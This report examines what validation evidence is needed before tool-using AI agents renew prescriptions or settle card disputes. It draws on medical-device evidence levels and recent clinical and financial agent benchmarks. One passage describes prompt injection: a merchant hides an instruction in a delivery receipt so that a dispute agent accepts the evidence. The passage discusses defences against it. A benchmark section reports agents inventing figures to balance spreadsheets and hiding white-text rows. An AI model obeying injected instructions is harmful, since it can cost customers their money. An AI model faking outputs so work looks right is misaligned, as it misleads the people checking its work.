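# The evidence required before tool-using AI agents enter clinical and financial operations

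## The three levels of evidence and the agents they would be applied to

An AI agent plans several steps and uses tools to act on other software, rather than only producing text. Clinics, hospitals, banks and payment companies have begun to give agents work that staff used to do, such as renewing prescriptions, placing orders, refunding charges and working through compliance cases. Regulators have not settled what a developer or institution must show before an agent takes on such work.

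Medical-device regulators have already set out what a manufacturer should show before doctors and patients rely on software with a medical purpose. They distinguish three levels of evidence, which show that the software works as specified, that it reliably produces the right output, and that using it achieves its purpose in real care. Banks have their own practice, model risk management, for validating, approving and monitoring the models they rely on. It is an open question whether the device regulators' levels can also organise the evidence for agents, and whether they can do so in banks as well as hospitals.

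### From scores and text to actions

Much of the software in hospitals and banks produces something for a person to read. One program calculates a patient's sepsis risk from vital signs and laboratory results, and another drafts replies to patients' messages. Some older software acts on its own, such as a bank's fraud system that declines a card payment when the fraud score passes a threshold. But an engineer decided in advance which action follows which score. An agent, by contrast, works out its own sequence of steps in each case.

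An agent consists of a language model, which only produces text, and a program that acts on that text. A developer gives the model a list of tools, with a description of what each one does and which values it needs. Given a task, the model writes a request in a fixed format, for example a request for one patient's medication list. The program runs that request against the real records system and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next request or a closing message. Each request to another system is a tool call. The full record of the agent's steps on a case (what it read, which tools it called, with what values, and what came back) is the trace.

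In clinical operations, a tool-using agent could schedule appointments, handle billing, ask insurers to approve treatments, sort patients' messages by urgency, order tests and prescribe. In finance, it could answer account questions, change customers' details, collect documents for money-laundering inquiries, issue refunds, make payments and grant credit. Some of these tasks are clerical and others are grave, but a task's name is a poor guide to what can go wrong. A scheduling agent that gives a patient with chest pain an appointment three weeks away has in effect made a clinical decision, and thieves taking over an account often start by changing the address. Anyone judging an agent therefore has to start from its intended use, which means the stated task, users, population and setting.

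### Two invented agents

Two made-up agents are the running examples. The first renews prescriptions at a primary-care clinic. Its intended use covers adults who ask for more of a long-term medicine that a clinician there has already prescribed, and it excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. A written protocol sets out when the agent may renew a prescription and when it must pass the request to a clinician.

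| Tool of the renewal agent | Action | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient record | Reads medicines, allergies, test results and past visits | Nothing to undo, unless it opens the wrong patient's record |
| Laboratory orders | Orders a blood test | Yes, until someone draws the blood |
| Pharmacy link | Sends a prescription | Yes, until the pharmacy hands over the medicine; never once the patient has taken it |
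| Patient messaging | Asks a question or reports the result | No; staff can only send a correction |
| Work queue | Refers the request to a clinician, or closes it | Staff can reopen a request, but the days without medicine stay lost |

Suppose a 61-year-old asks for three more months of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that can raise blood potassium. The protocol requires a potassium result from the past twelve months and allows a short supply while the patient waits for a test. The agent reads the medication list, which shows a dose of 20 mg a day, and then the test results, which show that the last potassium result is fourteen months old. It orders a new test, sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30 days instead of 90, and writes to the patient to explain why. The trace contains five tool calls. If the agent had mistakenly sent the pharmacy a dose of 40 mg, its message to the patient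 could have been identical, and a reviewer who read only that message would have missed the error.

The second agent settles card-payment disputes at a card-issuing bank. A customer reports that they did not make a payment, or that the goods never came. The bank can credit the customer provisionally and file a chargeback, which is a demand through the card network that the merchant's bank return the money. If the merchant contests the chargeback with evidence such as a delivery receipt, the agent must either accept that evidence or press the claim.

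| Tool of the dispute agent | Action | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account and card records | Reads the payment, the claim and the customer's history | Nothing to undo, unless it opens the wrong customer's account |
| Card controls | Blocks a card and orders a new one | The bank can lift some blocks, but payments that failed in the meantime stay failed |
| Account ledger | Credits the customer, or takes the credit back | The bank can reverse the entry, but may not recover money the customer has spent |
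| Card-network link | Files a chargeback, or accepts the merchant's evidence | The bank can withdraw a filing; after a missed deadline it usually cannot file at all |
| Customer messaging | Sends the decision | No; staff can only send a correction |

In both tables, most reversible actions can be undone only for a limited time, so reversing them depends on how quickly somebody notices the problem. An agent can also cause harm by failing to act. When a renewal request sits in the wrong queue, or the agent never files a chargeback, there is no faulty tool call for a reviewer to find.

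### The regulators' three questions

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of device regulators. Its main document on evidence for software is *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), usually called N41. It covers software that has its own medical purpose and is not part of a hardware medical device. IMDRF describes such software as an algorithm that processes patient data, with the help of reference data or rules, to produce an output that serves to inform, drive, diagnose or treat. IMDRF sets three questions about this process.

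Valid clinical association concerns the link between the software's output and the medical condition it is meant to address. The link should be clinically accepted or scientifically sound, and it should hold for the condition the manufacturer names. In analytical validation, the manufacturer shows that the software correctly turns input data into accurate, reliable and precise output. For IMDRF, this includes showing that the software meets its specification and that the specification fits the users' needs and the intended use. Clinical validation concerns whether using that output achieves the intended purpose in the target population and in the context of clinical care.

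The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of EU member-state representatives, wrote *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) with N41 in mind. One of its examples is an app that scores a person's sleep using a phone's or wearable's motion sensor and microphone, then uses the score to estimate whether a breathing machine will help with the person's sleep apnoea. Published research links sleep duration and fragmentation to sleep quality, but it does not firmly establish that sleep quality predicts success with the machine. The manufacturer must produce new data to fill that gap in the clinical association. Tests that the app reliably calculates the same score from the same recordings belong to technical performance, and an app could pass them while its claim about the breathing machine remained unsupported. For clinical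 performance, the group suggests a usability assessment and a study of existing data to check whether the app's predictions about treatment come true.

IMDRF calls analytical validation and clinical validation each "necessary for any SaMD", and says all such software should also demonstrate a valid clinical association. These are principles for regulators to adopt and have no legal force themselves. The amount of evidence increases with risk. IMDRF sorts software into four categories by how serious the patient's condition is and by whether the output treats or diagnoses, drives a clinical decision or only informs one, and it gives independent review more importance in the higher categories. IMDRF's options for a manufacturer that cannot produce the evidence include changing the software, narrowing the intended use, and selling the product without a medical claim. The whole scheme depends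 on what the manufacturer claims, so a manufacturer can avoid some evidence requirements by claiming less.

Clinical validation is also less demanding in practice than its wording suggests. IMDRF defines a clinically meaningful output by its positive impact on the health of a person or a population, but the measures it suggests are mostly of accuracy, such as sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom the software flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the software clears). Neither measures whether patients fared better. A manufacturer may also rely on existing studies, even of a different use, if it can justify the extrapolation. MDCG explains that the benefit of medical software may lie in accurate information, while the patient's final outcome depends on later tests and treatment. That is a fair position for a program that measures an aorta on a scan, but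 it relies on somebody else deciding what to do next.

MDCG adds that the three components do not have to be completed in order. For example, data from clinical use can help to establish the clinical association. "Level" here therefore describes how much a piece of evidence covers, not when a developer must gather it.

### Technical and analytical evidence

N41 uses the heading "Analytical / Technical Validation", and the European guidance also treats technical and analytical performance as one thing. Under that heading, MDCG accepts both tests of individual software units and tests of the finished product on previously collected patient data. These tests provide very different evidence. For the renewal agent, unit tests might show that the pharmacy link transmits a dose correctly, while tests on patient data might show that the agent picks the right dose.

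*Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)* (Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues, 2020) proposes a framework that separates three levels of evidence for wearable sensors and similar digital measures, mainly for use in clinical trials. Verification is done at the bench, before any human subject is involved. For example, an engineer puts a motion sensor on a shaking table with a known acceleration and checks its readings against that figure, over time and across several sensors, with the pass mark fixed beforehand. Analytical validation then tests the algorithm that turns the readings into a measure such as walking speed. People wear the device, and researchers compare its figures with a trusted reference such as a motion-capture system. Clinical validation tests whether the measure identifies or predicts a patient's condition in a stated context of use, and it generally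 requires people with and without the condition.

One reason to keep the first two levels separate is that different parties hold the evidence. Often only the manufacturer can see, and therefore verify, the sensor's underlying data, while the algorithm may come from another company. Goldsack and colleagues also warn that commercial manufacturers may test their algorithms only on a small group of healthy people in a laboratory, leaving a trial sponsor to repeat the work in the patients it is studying. Work on agents is divided in much the same way. One company trains the language model, a second writes the instructions and builds the tools, and a hospital or bank connects them to its own records. If technical and analytical evidence share a single heading, each party can easily assume that another has done the testing.

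V3 and N41 also define clinical validation differently. In V3, it covers only the link between a measure and a patient's condition. Goldsack and colleagues use the term clinical utility for whether using the product leads to better health, and place it outside the three components. A walking-speed measure could therefore pass all of V3 without any evidence that a patient benefited from it. N41 includes impact on health in clinical validation, at least in its definition.

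The terms below draw on both. Technical performance, also called verification, is whether the software and its parts meet their specification under test conditions. For example, a tester would check that the renewal agent's pharmacy link rejects a prescription with no dose. Analytical validity is whether the whole system accurately and repeatably turns its inputs into the intended output or action. For the lisinopril request above, a tester would check whether the agent orders the test and sends 30 days' supply, and whether it does so again on the tenth run. Clinical validity is used here in N41's broad sense, which includes what would count as utility under V3. For the renewal agent, it means that patients stay on the right medicine, with no more harm than when staff handled the requests.

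Because a bank has no patients, the general term for clinical validity is real-world validity, which means that using the agent achieves its purpose with real people and transactions. The dispute agent would have real-world validity if customers with good claims got their money back promptly and the bank did not pay out on bad ones. From here on, the three levels of evidence are technical performance, analytical validity, and clinical or real-world validity. N41's three questions differ from these levels because N41 combines the first two and adds valid clinical association. This report uses that term as N41 does and treats it as separate from the three levels.

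### The FDA's withdrawal of N41

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted N41 as guidance in December 2017 and withdrew it in January 2026. The agency's list, *Withdrawn or Expired Guidance*, dates the withdrawal to 6 January, while the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) and other accounts date it to 7 January. In the same week, the FDA loosened its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions. Sheppard Mullin read all three moves as one deregulatory push.

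The withdrawal took away less than it might seem, because the FDA had said in the preface to *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017), its edition of N41, that adoption did not change its existing regulatory expectations, including those for applications to sell a device. The regulatory consultant Sarah Fitzgerald found the withdrawal "a bit perplexing". In *FDA Updates Broaden Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software Devices Under Enforcement* (2026), she sees no significant gap in guidance on clinical studies, because the FDA still has general guidance on clinical studies of devices. But she thinks it has become harder to know how a company should validate some wellness products, such as a non-invasive glucose monitor.

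IMDRF still lists N41 as final, and its *Software as a Medical Device Working Group Update* (2026), from March, includes N41 among the group's five published documents. The FDA co-chairs that group with Health Canada, although it no longer issues N41 in the United States. A month later, a draft from IMDRF, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), cited N41. The draft names a risk that N41 does not discuss, which is that a device may get worse because another company has changed the general-purpose model inside it. It also cautions that it is not comprehensive for devices built on generative, autonomous or adaptive models, which may need further considerations. That caution is relevant to both invented agents, since they would run on generative models and act with some autonomy.

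## Whether the three levels fit software that acts

In N41's model, software turns patient data into a defined output that somebody uses. IMDRF therefore links the risks and benefits of such software largely to the chance that its output is wrong. An agent fits this model badly because it also acts, so it might pass at all three levels of evidence and still be unfit to renew prescriptions or settle card disputes.

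Anyone who relies on an agent needs to know whether its parts work, whether it does the right thing, and whether that helps anybody. These questions can have different answers, which is a reason to apply the three levels to agents anyway. But that requires each question to keep a clear meaning when the output is an action, which is doubtful.

### How agents depart from N41's model

Unlike a conventional program, whose input data someone else selects, the renewal agent decides which parts of the record to open. Suppose the medication list still shows lisinopril, but a kidney specialist's letter, filed under past visits, advises stopping it. An agent that reads only the list and the potassium results will renew the drug, despite having correctly processed everything it read. Analytical validity fits this case poorly because N41 treats the input data as given. A tester who gives the agent preselected,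 relevant data has already done the hard part of the task. The test needs to start from a given state of the full record and check whether the agent takes the right permitted action every time, so that an agent that never opens the letter fails.

The output is also a sequence of actions, and more than one sequence may be correct. The renewal agent can order the blood test before or after it sends the prescription. If it sends a prescription for 40 mg, notices the mistake and replaces it with one for 20 mg, the final record is correct, but the pharmacy may already have handed over the wrong tablets. A tester therefore has to judge the steps as well as the final record.

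Evidence that an agent gets single steps right does not show how often it gets a whole task right. If each of five tool calls is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, all five are right about 95% of the time. For twenty calls, the figure is about 82%. Real errors are rarely independent, and an agent may catch some of its own, so only a test of the whole sequence gives the actual figure. Dinc and Ardic add in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) that agents often fail through the workflow rather than a wrong prediction. An agent may stop too early, use the wrong tool or fail to report that a case is ambiguous.

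An agent's decisions can also affect the requests it handles later. Suppose the lisinopril patient still has not had the blood test a month later and asks for more. The agent finds an old potassium result and an outstanding order, and sends another 30-day supply. If the protocol sets no limit on short supplies, the agent could repeat this all year. Every renewal would follow the protocol, but the patient would go another year without the test it is meant to ensure. A set of separate past cases cannot reveal this fault, because each case ends after one request. Replaying a year of a patient's real history is not much better, because that history reflects what the staff did and is no longer a guide once the agent acts differently. Dinc and Ardic make the same criticism of current benchmarks, which mostly score isolated predictions on static data.

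Regulators have considered software with feedback before. One of MDCG's examples is software that analyses exhaled carbon dioxide to control a ventilator's settings, and each change of setting affects the breaths the software analyses next. But its developer knows in advance which quantity it reads and which settings it can change. The renewal agent's actions affect its later inputs through patients, laboratories and pharmacies. This makes both analytical and clinical validity harder to assess, and the restated question has to cover several rounds: does the agent keep taking the right action as the record changes, partly because of its own earlier actions?

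All three levels depend on a stated intended use, which is hard to keep to when an agent accepts free text. A 34-year-old asking for more lisinopril might mention in the same message that she is trying to become pregnant. Lisinopril can injure a fetus, so her request is no longer a routine renewal, but no field on a form marks the change. Valid clinical association also becomes harder to show. IMDRF expects a manufacturer to link the output to a named condition, but the renewal agent covers dozens of medicines, and the link between lisinopril and potassium does not show which test a thyroid drug requires. IMDRF's *Clinical Evidence for IVD Medical Devices* (2026), a draft on tests of blood, tissue and other specimens, requires software to give accurate and reliable outputs "across all anticipated input scenarios". Analytical validation is therefore harder too, because nobody can list those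 scenarios when patients may write anything.

One solution is to divide the open range into permitted tasks, gather evidence for each, and test separately whether the agent refers everything else to a clinician. The FDA raised another possibility in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), reports the agency's reasoning that nobody can test a device with open-ended inputs on every scenario, just as nobody tests clinicians on every scenario they might meet. The FDA therefore suggests testing a range of competences, which assumes that good performance in the sampled situations carries over to the others. A clinic can rely much less on that assumption by keeping the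 list of permitted medicines short, but this makes the agent less useful.

Finally, the company that supplies the language model may replace it. The clinic's tools and protocol stay the same, and so does the evidence that potassium matters for lisinopril. But the clinic tested the agent's decisions on the old model. It can use the three levels to decide what to repeat. It needs to redo the analytical tests but can keep the results of most technical tests. The evidence about patients' outcomes holds only as far as the new agent behaves like the old one. A claim about an agent should therefore name the model version, instructions and tools.

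The clinic depends on the supplier to know which version it is using. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FDA paper, notes that monitoring may need to cover the underlying general-purpose model as well as the manufacturer's own. The FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information with it in confidence. According to Innolitics, this could include commitments to give notice of updates.

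The table restates the levels with these changes and adds a row for valid association.

| | Restated question | Renewal agent | Dispute agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Does each tool meet its specification, and do the limits hold whatever the model requests? | The pharmacy link transmits 20 mg as 20 mg and rejects every opioid | The ledger posts a credit once even if the agent sends the request twice, and rejects credits above a fixed sum |
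| Valid association | Do the records and rules behind a decision bear on the matter it decides? | A recent potassium result is a sound guide to whether lisinopril is still safe | A delivery receipt is a sound guide to whether the customer received the goods |
| Analytical validity | From this state of the records, does the agent take a right and permitted course of action, repeatably and over several rounds? | It orders the overdue test and sends 30 days' supply; a month later, with still no test, it refers the patient to a clinician | It notices that the receipt shows another address and presses the claim before the deadline |
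| Clinical or real-world validity | When the agent handles the real flow of work, do people fare at least as well as under the old process? | Patients spend fewer days without medicine, and no more of them develop high potassium | Customers with good claims get their money sooner, and neither false claims nor wrongful losses to merchants increase |

### Validity and utility

Clinical validity in N41's broad sense covers both whether the software is right about the patient and whether the patient benefits. People who evaluate genetic tests treat these as separate questions. Their ACCE framework, which Haddow and Palomaki described in 2003, is named for analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility and ethical, legal and social implications. According to *Introduction to ACCE*, analytic validity concerns whether a test accurately and reliably measures the genotype, the gene variant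 a person carries. Clinical validity concerns whether the test detects or predicts the disorder. Clinical utility covers the risks and benefits of introducing the test into routine practice, so a test that perfectly predicts an untreatable disorder might still not be worth offering.

ACCE reviewers specify the disorder and the setting, then work through 44 questions. Sixteen concern utility, twice as many as concern clinical validity. They include whether an effective remedy exists, whether people can get it, what staff and facilities are available, and what pilot trials found. The National Academies' *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017) lists ACCE among four common methods of evaluating tests, all of which cover analytic validity, clinical validity and clinical utility.

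In medical software the terms are less settled. ACCE, for example, treats sensitivity as part of clinical validity. IMDRF's N41 lists it as a measure of clinical validation, in the same box as the number needed to treat (how many patients must receive a treatment for one to benefit). *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) classes sensitivity as technical performance. Its clinical performance category includes measures that depend on how common the condition is, such as the share of flagged patients who have it.

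IMDRF has also changed how it uses these terms. In its 2016 draft of N41, it defined "clinical validity" and "clinical performance" under separate headings. In a presentation on the final version, IMDRF (2017) gave "clinical performance" as another name for "clinical validation". In its 2026 draft on specimen tests, IMDRF uses "clinical performance" for results that correlate with a condition, and "clinical benefit" for a positive impact on patient management or public health. A developer who claims "clinical validity" for an agent could mean any of these.

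The confusion is less harmful when a person decides whether to act on the output. Under IMDRF's 2026 draft, the final clinical decision must rest with qualified professionals. When the renewal agent acts alone, no professional makes that decision, and the developer can no longer rely on someone else to turn the output into a benefit for the patient.

Suppose a clinic finds that its agent handles 99% of real requests correctly, but patients wait as long for their medicine as before because the delay is at the pharmacy. Or suppose nervous clinicians re-check every renewal, so the clinic saves no time. By ACCE's standards, the clinic has good evidence of the agent's clinical validity but none of its utility. A manufacturer following N41 could report the 99% as clinical validation without showing utility.

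An accurate agent can also do harm through its speed or volume. For example, an agent clearing a backlog over one weekend might find 1,500 patients on lisinopril whose potassium results are out of date. It would order a blood test and send a 30-day prescription for each, as the protocol requires. If the clinic could take blood from only 40 people a day, it would see 840 patients in the about 21 working days before the supplies ran out, and the other 660 would run out of medicine before their test. Staff working through the same backlog by hand would spread the orders over weeks or months. Tests of individual decisions would not find the fault, because every decision would be correct. ACCE's question about staff and facilities comes closer to the problem than anything in N41's list of measures.

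An agent's speed also lets ordinary mistakes reach more people. The number affected depends on the error rate, the number of cases handled each day and how many days pass before somebody notices. If someone types a wrong dose into the protocol, a nurse who knows the drug may question it at the first request, while an agent may apply it to several hundred patients overnight.

A claim of clinical validity for an agent needs two separate figures, one for how often its actions were right for real patients and one for how patients fared compared with those under the old process. The clinic has to calculate the second figure across everyone it serves, including people whose blood tests moved back in the queue.

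### From patients to payments

In a card dispute, the equivalent of the target condition is a disputed fact, such as whether the customer made the payment or whether the goods arrived, together with the card network's rule on who then bears the loss. Valid association means that the agent's evidence is relevant to that fact. A courier's receipt, for example, shows that a parcel reached some address, which is weak evidence that this customer received these goods. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis later, through a biopsy or as the illness develops, but a bank may never learn who was telling the truth, only who won or gave up. If the bank scores the agent against its staff's past decisions, it measures the agent's agreement with the staff.

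The population consists of claims arriving over time, not people. One customer may file no claims in ten years and another may file thirty in a month, so a high score across claims can hide poor treatment of customers who rarely file them. The population must also include merchants, who did not choose the bank's agent but lose money when it makes mistakes.

The outcome should be that the money reaches whoever is entitled to it, promptly and at reasonable cost. The bank has to state whose benefit counts. IMDRF defines a clinically meaningful output by its effect on health, so a device maker cannot easily substitute its own profit. But a bank that gave its agent the purpose of "reducing losses from disputes" could achieve it by rejecting valid claims from customers who are unlikely to appeal.

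The analogy starts to fail when some customers try to defeat the agent. Patients sometimes mislead a clinic, for instance to obtain opioids, but potassium levels do not change because somebody has learned how the clinic's software works. Suppose a bank tests the dispute agent on a month's 10,000 claims, of which 200 were false, and the agent wrongly pays 10 of those. At $80 a claim, the bank would lose $800. After release, thieves discover a wording that gets false claims paid 90% of the time, and they submit 2,000 such claims in a month, so the bank loses $144,000. The test result was correct for the claims in the test, but releasing the agent changed which claims came in. Evidence of real-world validity in finance therefore has to cover people who probe the agent, and it probably goes out of date faster than clinical evidence.

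One reason to require less evidence before release in finance than in medicine is that a bank can repay most financial losses, with interest, whereas a hospital cannot undo a stroke. The bank can also cap what the agent pays out, set money aside for errors and learn from live cases. But it can repay only the errors that somebody finds. A customer who accepts a wrongful refusal never gets the money, and if the refusal causes a customer to miss the rent, a later refund does not cover the resulting loss. To measure harm, the bank therefore needs to know not only its error rate but also what share of its errors it finds and repays, and how soon.

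Harm can also spread across a market to people no single bank would study. Suppose several banks run dispute agents on the same language model, and the agents file chargebacks slightly too readily. Each bank's customers are content and its figures look good. Merchants bear the cost, a little from each bank, and some raise their prices or stop taking cards. The agents might also all file chargebacks against one struggling merchant in the same week, cutting off the revenue it needs to ship goods customers are waiting for. Antibiotic resistance is a partial parallel in medicine, since a treatment that suits each patient harms other people later. A bank that studies only its own customers cannot detect this kind of effect, however large the study, so someone with data from many banks and merchants would have to look for it.

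### Arguments for and against the framework

Separate levels prevent a developer from presenting one kind of evidence as another. A vendor may show that 99.9% of tool calls reached the right system in the right format. That is technical performance, and an agent that sent wrong doses in the right format could match it. Agreement with clinicians on past cases is analytical evidence, and does not show how the agent affects the queue for blood tests. Shorter waits are evidence of benefit, but they do not rule out a rare and dangerous fault. If a fault kills one patient in every 10,000 renewals, a trial of 1,000 renewals would record no such death about nine times in ten. High scores for the language model alone do not belong at any level, because they measure a component and not the agent. In the FDA's paper, as quoted by Innolitics, the evaluation likewise covers the device as deployed, "not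 the foundation model standing alone".

López Medina and colleagues reviewed 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on clinical AI and judged that only 11.4% were rigorous and included validation aligned with the intended use.

IMDRF allows some trade-off between levels. Under its 2026 draft, a manufacturer may put more weight on clinical performance when nobody can say what the correct analytical result would be, as with software that detects tissue patterns even trained experts cannot verify. There is little reason to apply this exception to the renewal agent, because its trace contains the dose it sent and a pharmacist can say whether that dose was right. The exception suits the dispute agent better, because the truth about a disputed payment often stays unknown.

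Some critics would organise the evidence by autonomy instead. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical language models by what they may do, from giving general information to using tools under supervision, and matches the evidence to each step. Even at the top step the model only queues actions for explicit review, so the scale does not cover an agent that sends prescriptions itself. The FDA's range goes further, and Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives prescribing medication as an example of a fully autonomous function within it. Autonomy is a good guide to how much evidence to demand, but it does not settle what that evidence should be about. A clinic that lets its agent send prescriptions instead of queueing them needs stronger analytical evidence, since staff no longer catch the errors.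 It also needs new clinical evidence, because results from the supervised agent include the staff's corrections.

A more damaging objection is that the levels have no place for permissions, security or recovery from error. They concern what an agent does, so they can miss what its permissions would allow it to do. Two renewal agents might behave identically in every test even though only one has a pharmacy link that accepts opioids. Writing the limit into the specification partly answers the objection, because checking it then becomes part of technical performance, as in the table. The check can establish that the link rejects opioids, but not that the clinic has chosen the right limit or specified the others it needs.

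Security fits the three levels less well. A merchant could hide an instruction in a delivery receipt, telling the agent to accept the evidence. The agent receives the receipt as text, along with its genuine instructions, and might obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A tester can treat it as a question of analytical validity on hostile inputs, and according to Innolitics, the FDA's paper includes prompt injection among the things to test. But an accuracy figure predicts future performance well only if future cases resemble the test sample, and attackers look for cases the sample left out. Passing the test shows only that the agent resisted the attacks it was tested on, so the bank still needs limits that contain the damage when another attack succeeds, such as a cap on refunds that the model cannot change.

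The framework partly covers recovery from error. Under N41's account of risk, two agents with the same error rate look equally good, even if staff can reverse one agent's mistakes within the hour but find the other's only after a month. A tester can assess some of this under analytical validity by making the pharmacy link fail halfway through a case. A good agent would detect the failure, avoid sending a duplicate prescription, and ask for help if it could not tell what had gone through. The FDA's paper, again by Innolitics' account, covers recognising tool errors and stopping for a human check before irreversible actions. The rest depends on the institution. How quickly somebody spots a wrong dose depends on who reads the work queue at the weekend and whether the pharmacy answers the telephone. The same agent could therefore be acceptable in one clinic and too dangerous in another, so its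 developer cannot determine whether it is suitable for a particular clinic by testing the agent alone.

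## Benchmark scores as grounds for confidence

Developers and buyers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Running a benchmark costs far less than studying an agent at work, so a clinic or bank choosing an agent will probably see benchmark scores before any other evidence.

### How a score is made

A benchmark tests a model on a small sample of tasks from some larger body of work. Benchmarks for agents also include an environment, such as a copy of a health-record system, where tool calls take effect but no patient is at risk. The grader of each attempt may be a program that checks the final record, a human expert or another language model. If it marks every task 1 or 0, the score is the share of tasks marked 1.

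A benchmark score estimates how often the same agent would succeed on more tasks chosen the same way, with the same environment and grader. The estimate is rough when there are few tasks. For a score p on N independent tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). If an agent passes 46 of 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the agent's long-run success rate could plausibly be from 36% to 56%.

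An agent with a perfect benchmark score can still make many errors in use. An agent that gets 1% of tasks wrong has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, so a perfect score on 300 tasks only makes error rates above 1% unlikely. At a clinic with 200 renewal requests a day, a 1% error rate means about two mistakes a day. The calculation also assumes that the clinic's requests resemble the benchmark's tasks, and adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't make the resemblance any closer.

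### Clinical benchmarks

In MedAgentBench, an agent works in a simulated health record on 300 tasks that clinicians wrote from ten templates. Most tasks take a single step, such as looking up a laboratory value or placing an order. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a paper on a suite of medical benchmarks, the agent gets one attempt and at most eight rounds, and it passes if it sends the right requests to the record system and produces the information or order the task called for. Models in the original study scored between 4.0% and 69.7%. A follow-up paper reported 91% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 98% with an added memory component.

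*Cura 1T* (2026), a paper on a healthcare model of the same name, shows how a developer can raise this score. The model it started from often chose the right action but left out a required field or entered a wrong code, so the record system rejected the request. The developers trained the model on invented examples of the same kinds of request for new patients and fixed a fault in their test set-up. Success rose from 84.7% to 97.3%, compared with 93.7% for the best frontier model in the comparison. Fewer rejected requests would help a clinic, but learning to write valid requests gives little reason to expect that an agent would find a specialist's letter advising against lisinopril.

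*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) sets longer tasks, which need 27 tool calls on average. It adapts 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor sent a specialist a written question. Each task has its own copy of a record system, loaded with a disguised version of a real Stanford patient's record. In one task, the agent might have to find test results from several visits, calculate a stroke-risk score, prescribe a drug and write a note. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks, which have 670 graded checkpoints in total. For a prescription, a program checks the record afterwards for an order with the right drug, dose and frequency. A language model grades the written reasoning using a scoring guide.

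In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 46% of these tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%, and the best model with openly available weights completed 19%. The models succeeded on all three runs of a task even less often. GPT-4.1, which is older than all three models, had scored 98% on MedAgentBench, so a model could score very high on that benchmark and still fail most tasks that resemble a doctor's work.

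*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, tests newer models on 75 tasks, including correcting X-ray reports, choosing tissue slides that contain tumour and finding errors planted in a patient database. The marking is strict. On a CT scan, for example, the agent must label every listed abnormality correctly to pass. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 57.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 50.7% each. The lead was five tasks, and each agent had only one scored attempt per task, so a second run could change the order. None of the nine task categories involves prescribing or ordering anything, so these scores, though the most recent, are a poor guide to the renewal agent.

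### Financial benchmarks

Financial benchmarks have focused on analysts' work, such as reading company filings and building spreadsheets. The second version of *Finance Agent*, from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, has 927 questions. One task is to rank major US banks by how far their capital exceeds the regulatory minimum. Each question has weighted checks, and an answer that fails an essential check gets no credit. As of 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%, including partial credit. Vals AI reports the highest share of answers passing every check as 50.9% in one place and 55.8% in another. This stricter measure matters more for an agent that acts, because an analyst can often repair a mostly right answer, but a refund sent to the wrong customer is of little use to a bank even if the amount and date are right.

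*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes 220 investment-research requests with 11,543 pass-or-fail criteria. The researchers work at Samaya AI, whose agent came first with 56.0%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came next among the models they tested, with 49.2%. Samaya selected the 220 requests from a pool of more than 4,500 and kept the rest for internal development and future releases. Its agent may therefore have benefited from development on similar requests that its competitors did not have.

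### FrontierFinance and its human baseline

A different benchmark with the same name compares agents with people. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, April 2026), by researchers at Kensho, S&P Global and MIT, sets 25 financial modelling tasks. Each requires a complete spreadsheet, such as one that projects a company's accounts or values a buyout funded largely by debt. The agent must find the company's filings online, choose assumptions and link thousands of cells so that changing one assumption updates the result. It can type commands and operate a desktop computer.

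Graders score each spreadsheet against a guide with up to 140 criteria and deduct more for faults that would take a person longer to fix. Because grading took more than 2.5 hours per task, people graded only ten of the 25 tasks. Finance professionals with two to five years' experience had built their own spreadsheets for the same ten.

| Ten tasks graded by people | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
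|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Lowest score on any task | 67.6% | 49.2% | 35.3% |
| Average hours per task | 18.3 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Spreadsheets easier to rebuild than to repair | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Both agents were good at extracting information from filings but much worse at building a spreadsheet that someone else could check. They often entered fixed numbers where formulas belonged. One agent built about 88 hidden rows in white text to imitate a standard spreadsheet function. In other cases, the agents made a balance sheet balance by inserting implausible, invented figures. The human experts' spreadsheets worked properly, but some of their forecasts were simplistic.

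The averages make the human experts' lead over GPT-5.4 look more certain than it is. GPT-5.4 outscored the human expert on three of the ten tasks, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the ten pairs of scores runs from about 2 points in GPT-5.4's favour to 14 points in the experts' favour. The same calculation puts the experts 5 to 26 points ahead of Opus 4.6. The graders also differed, with a finance expert marking the human participants' work and trained data annotators, supervised by a finance analyst, marking the agents' work. The human participants worked without their usual plug-ins, which may have slowed them down.

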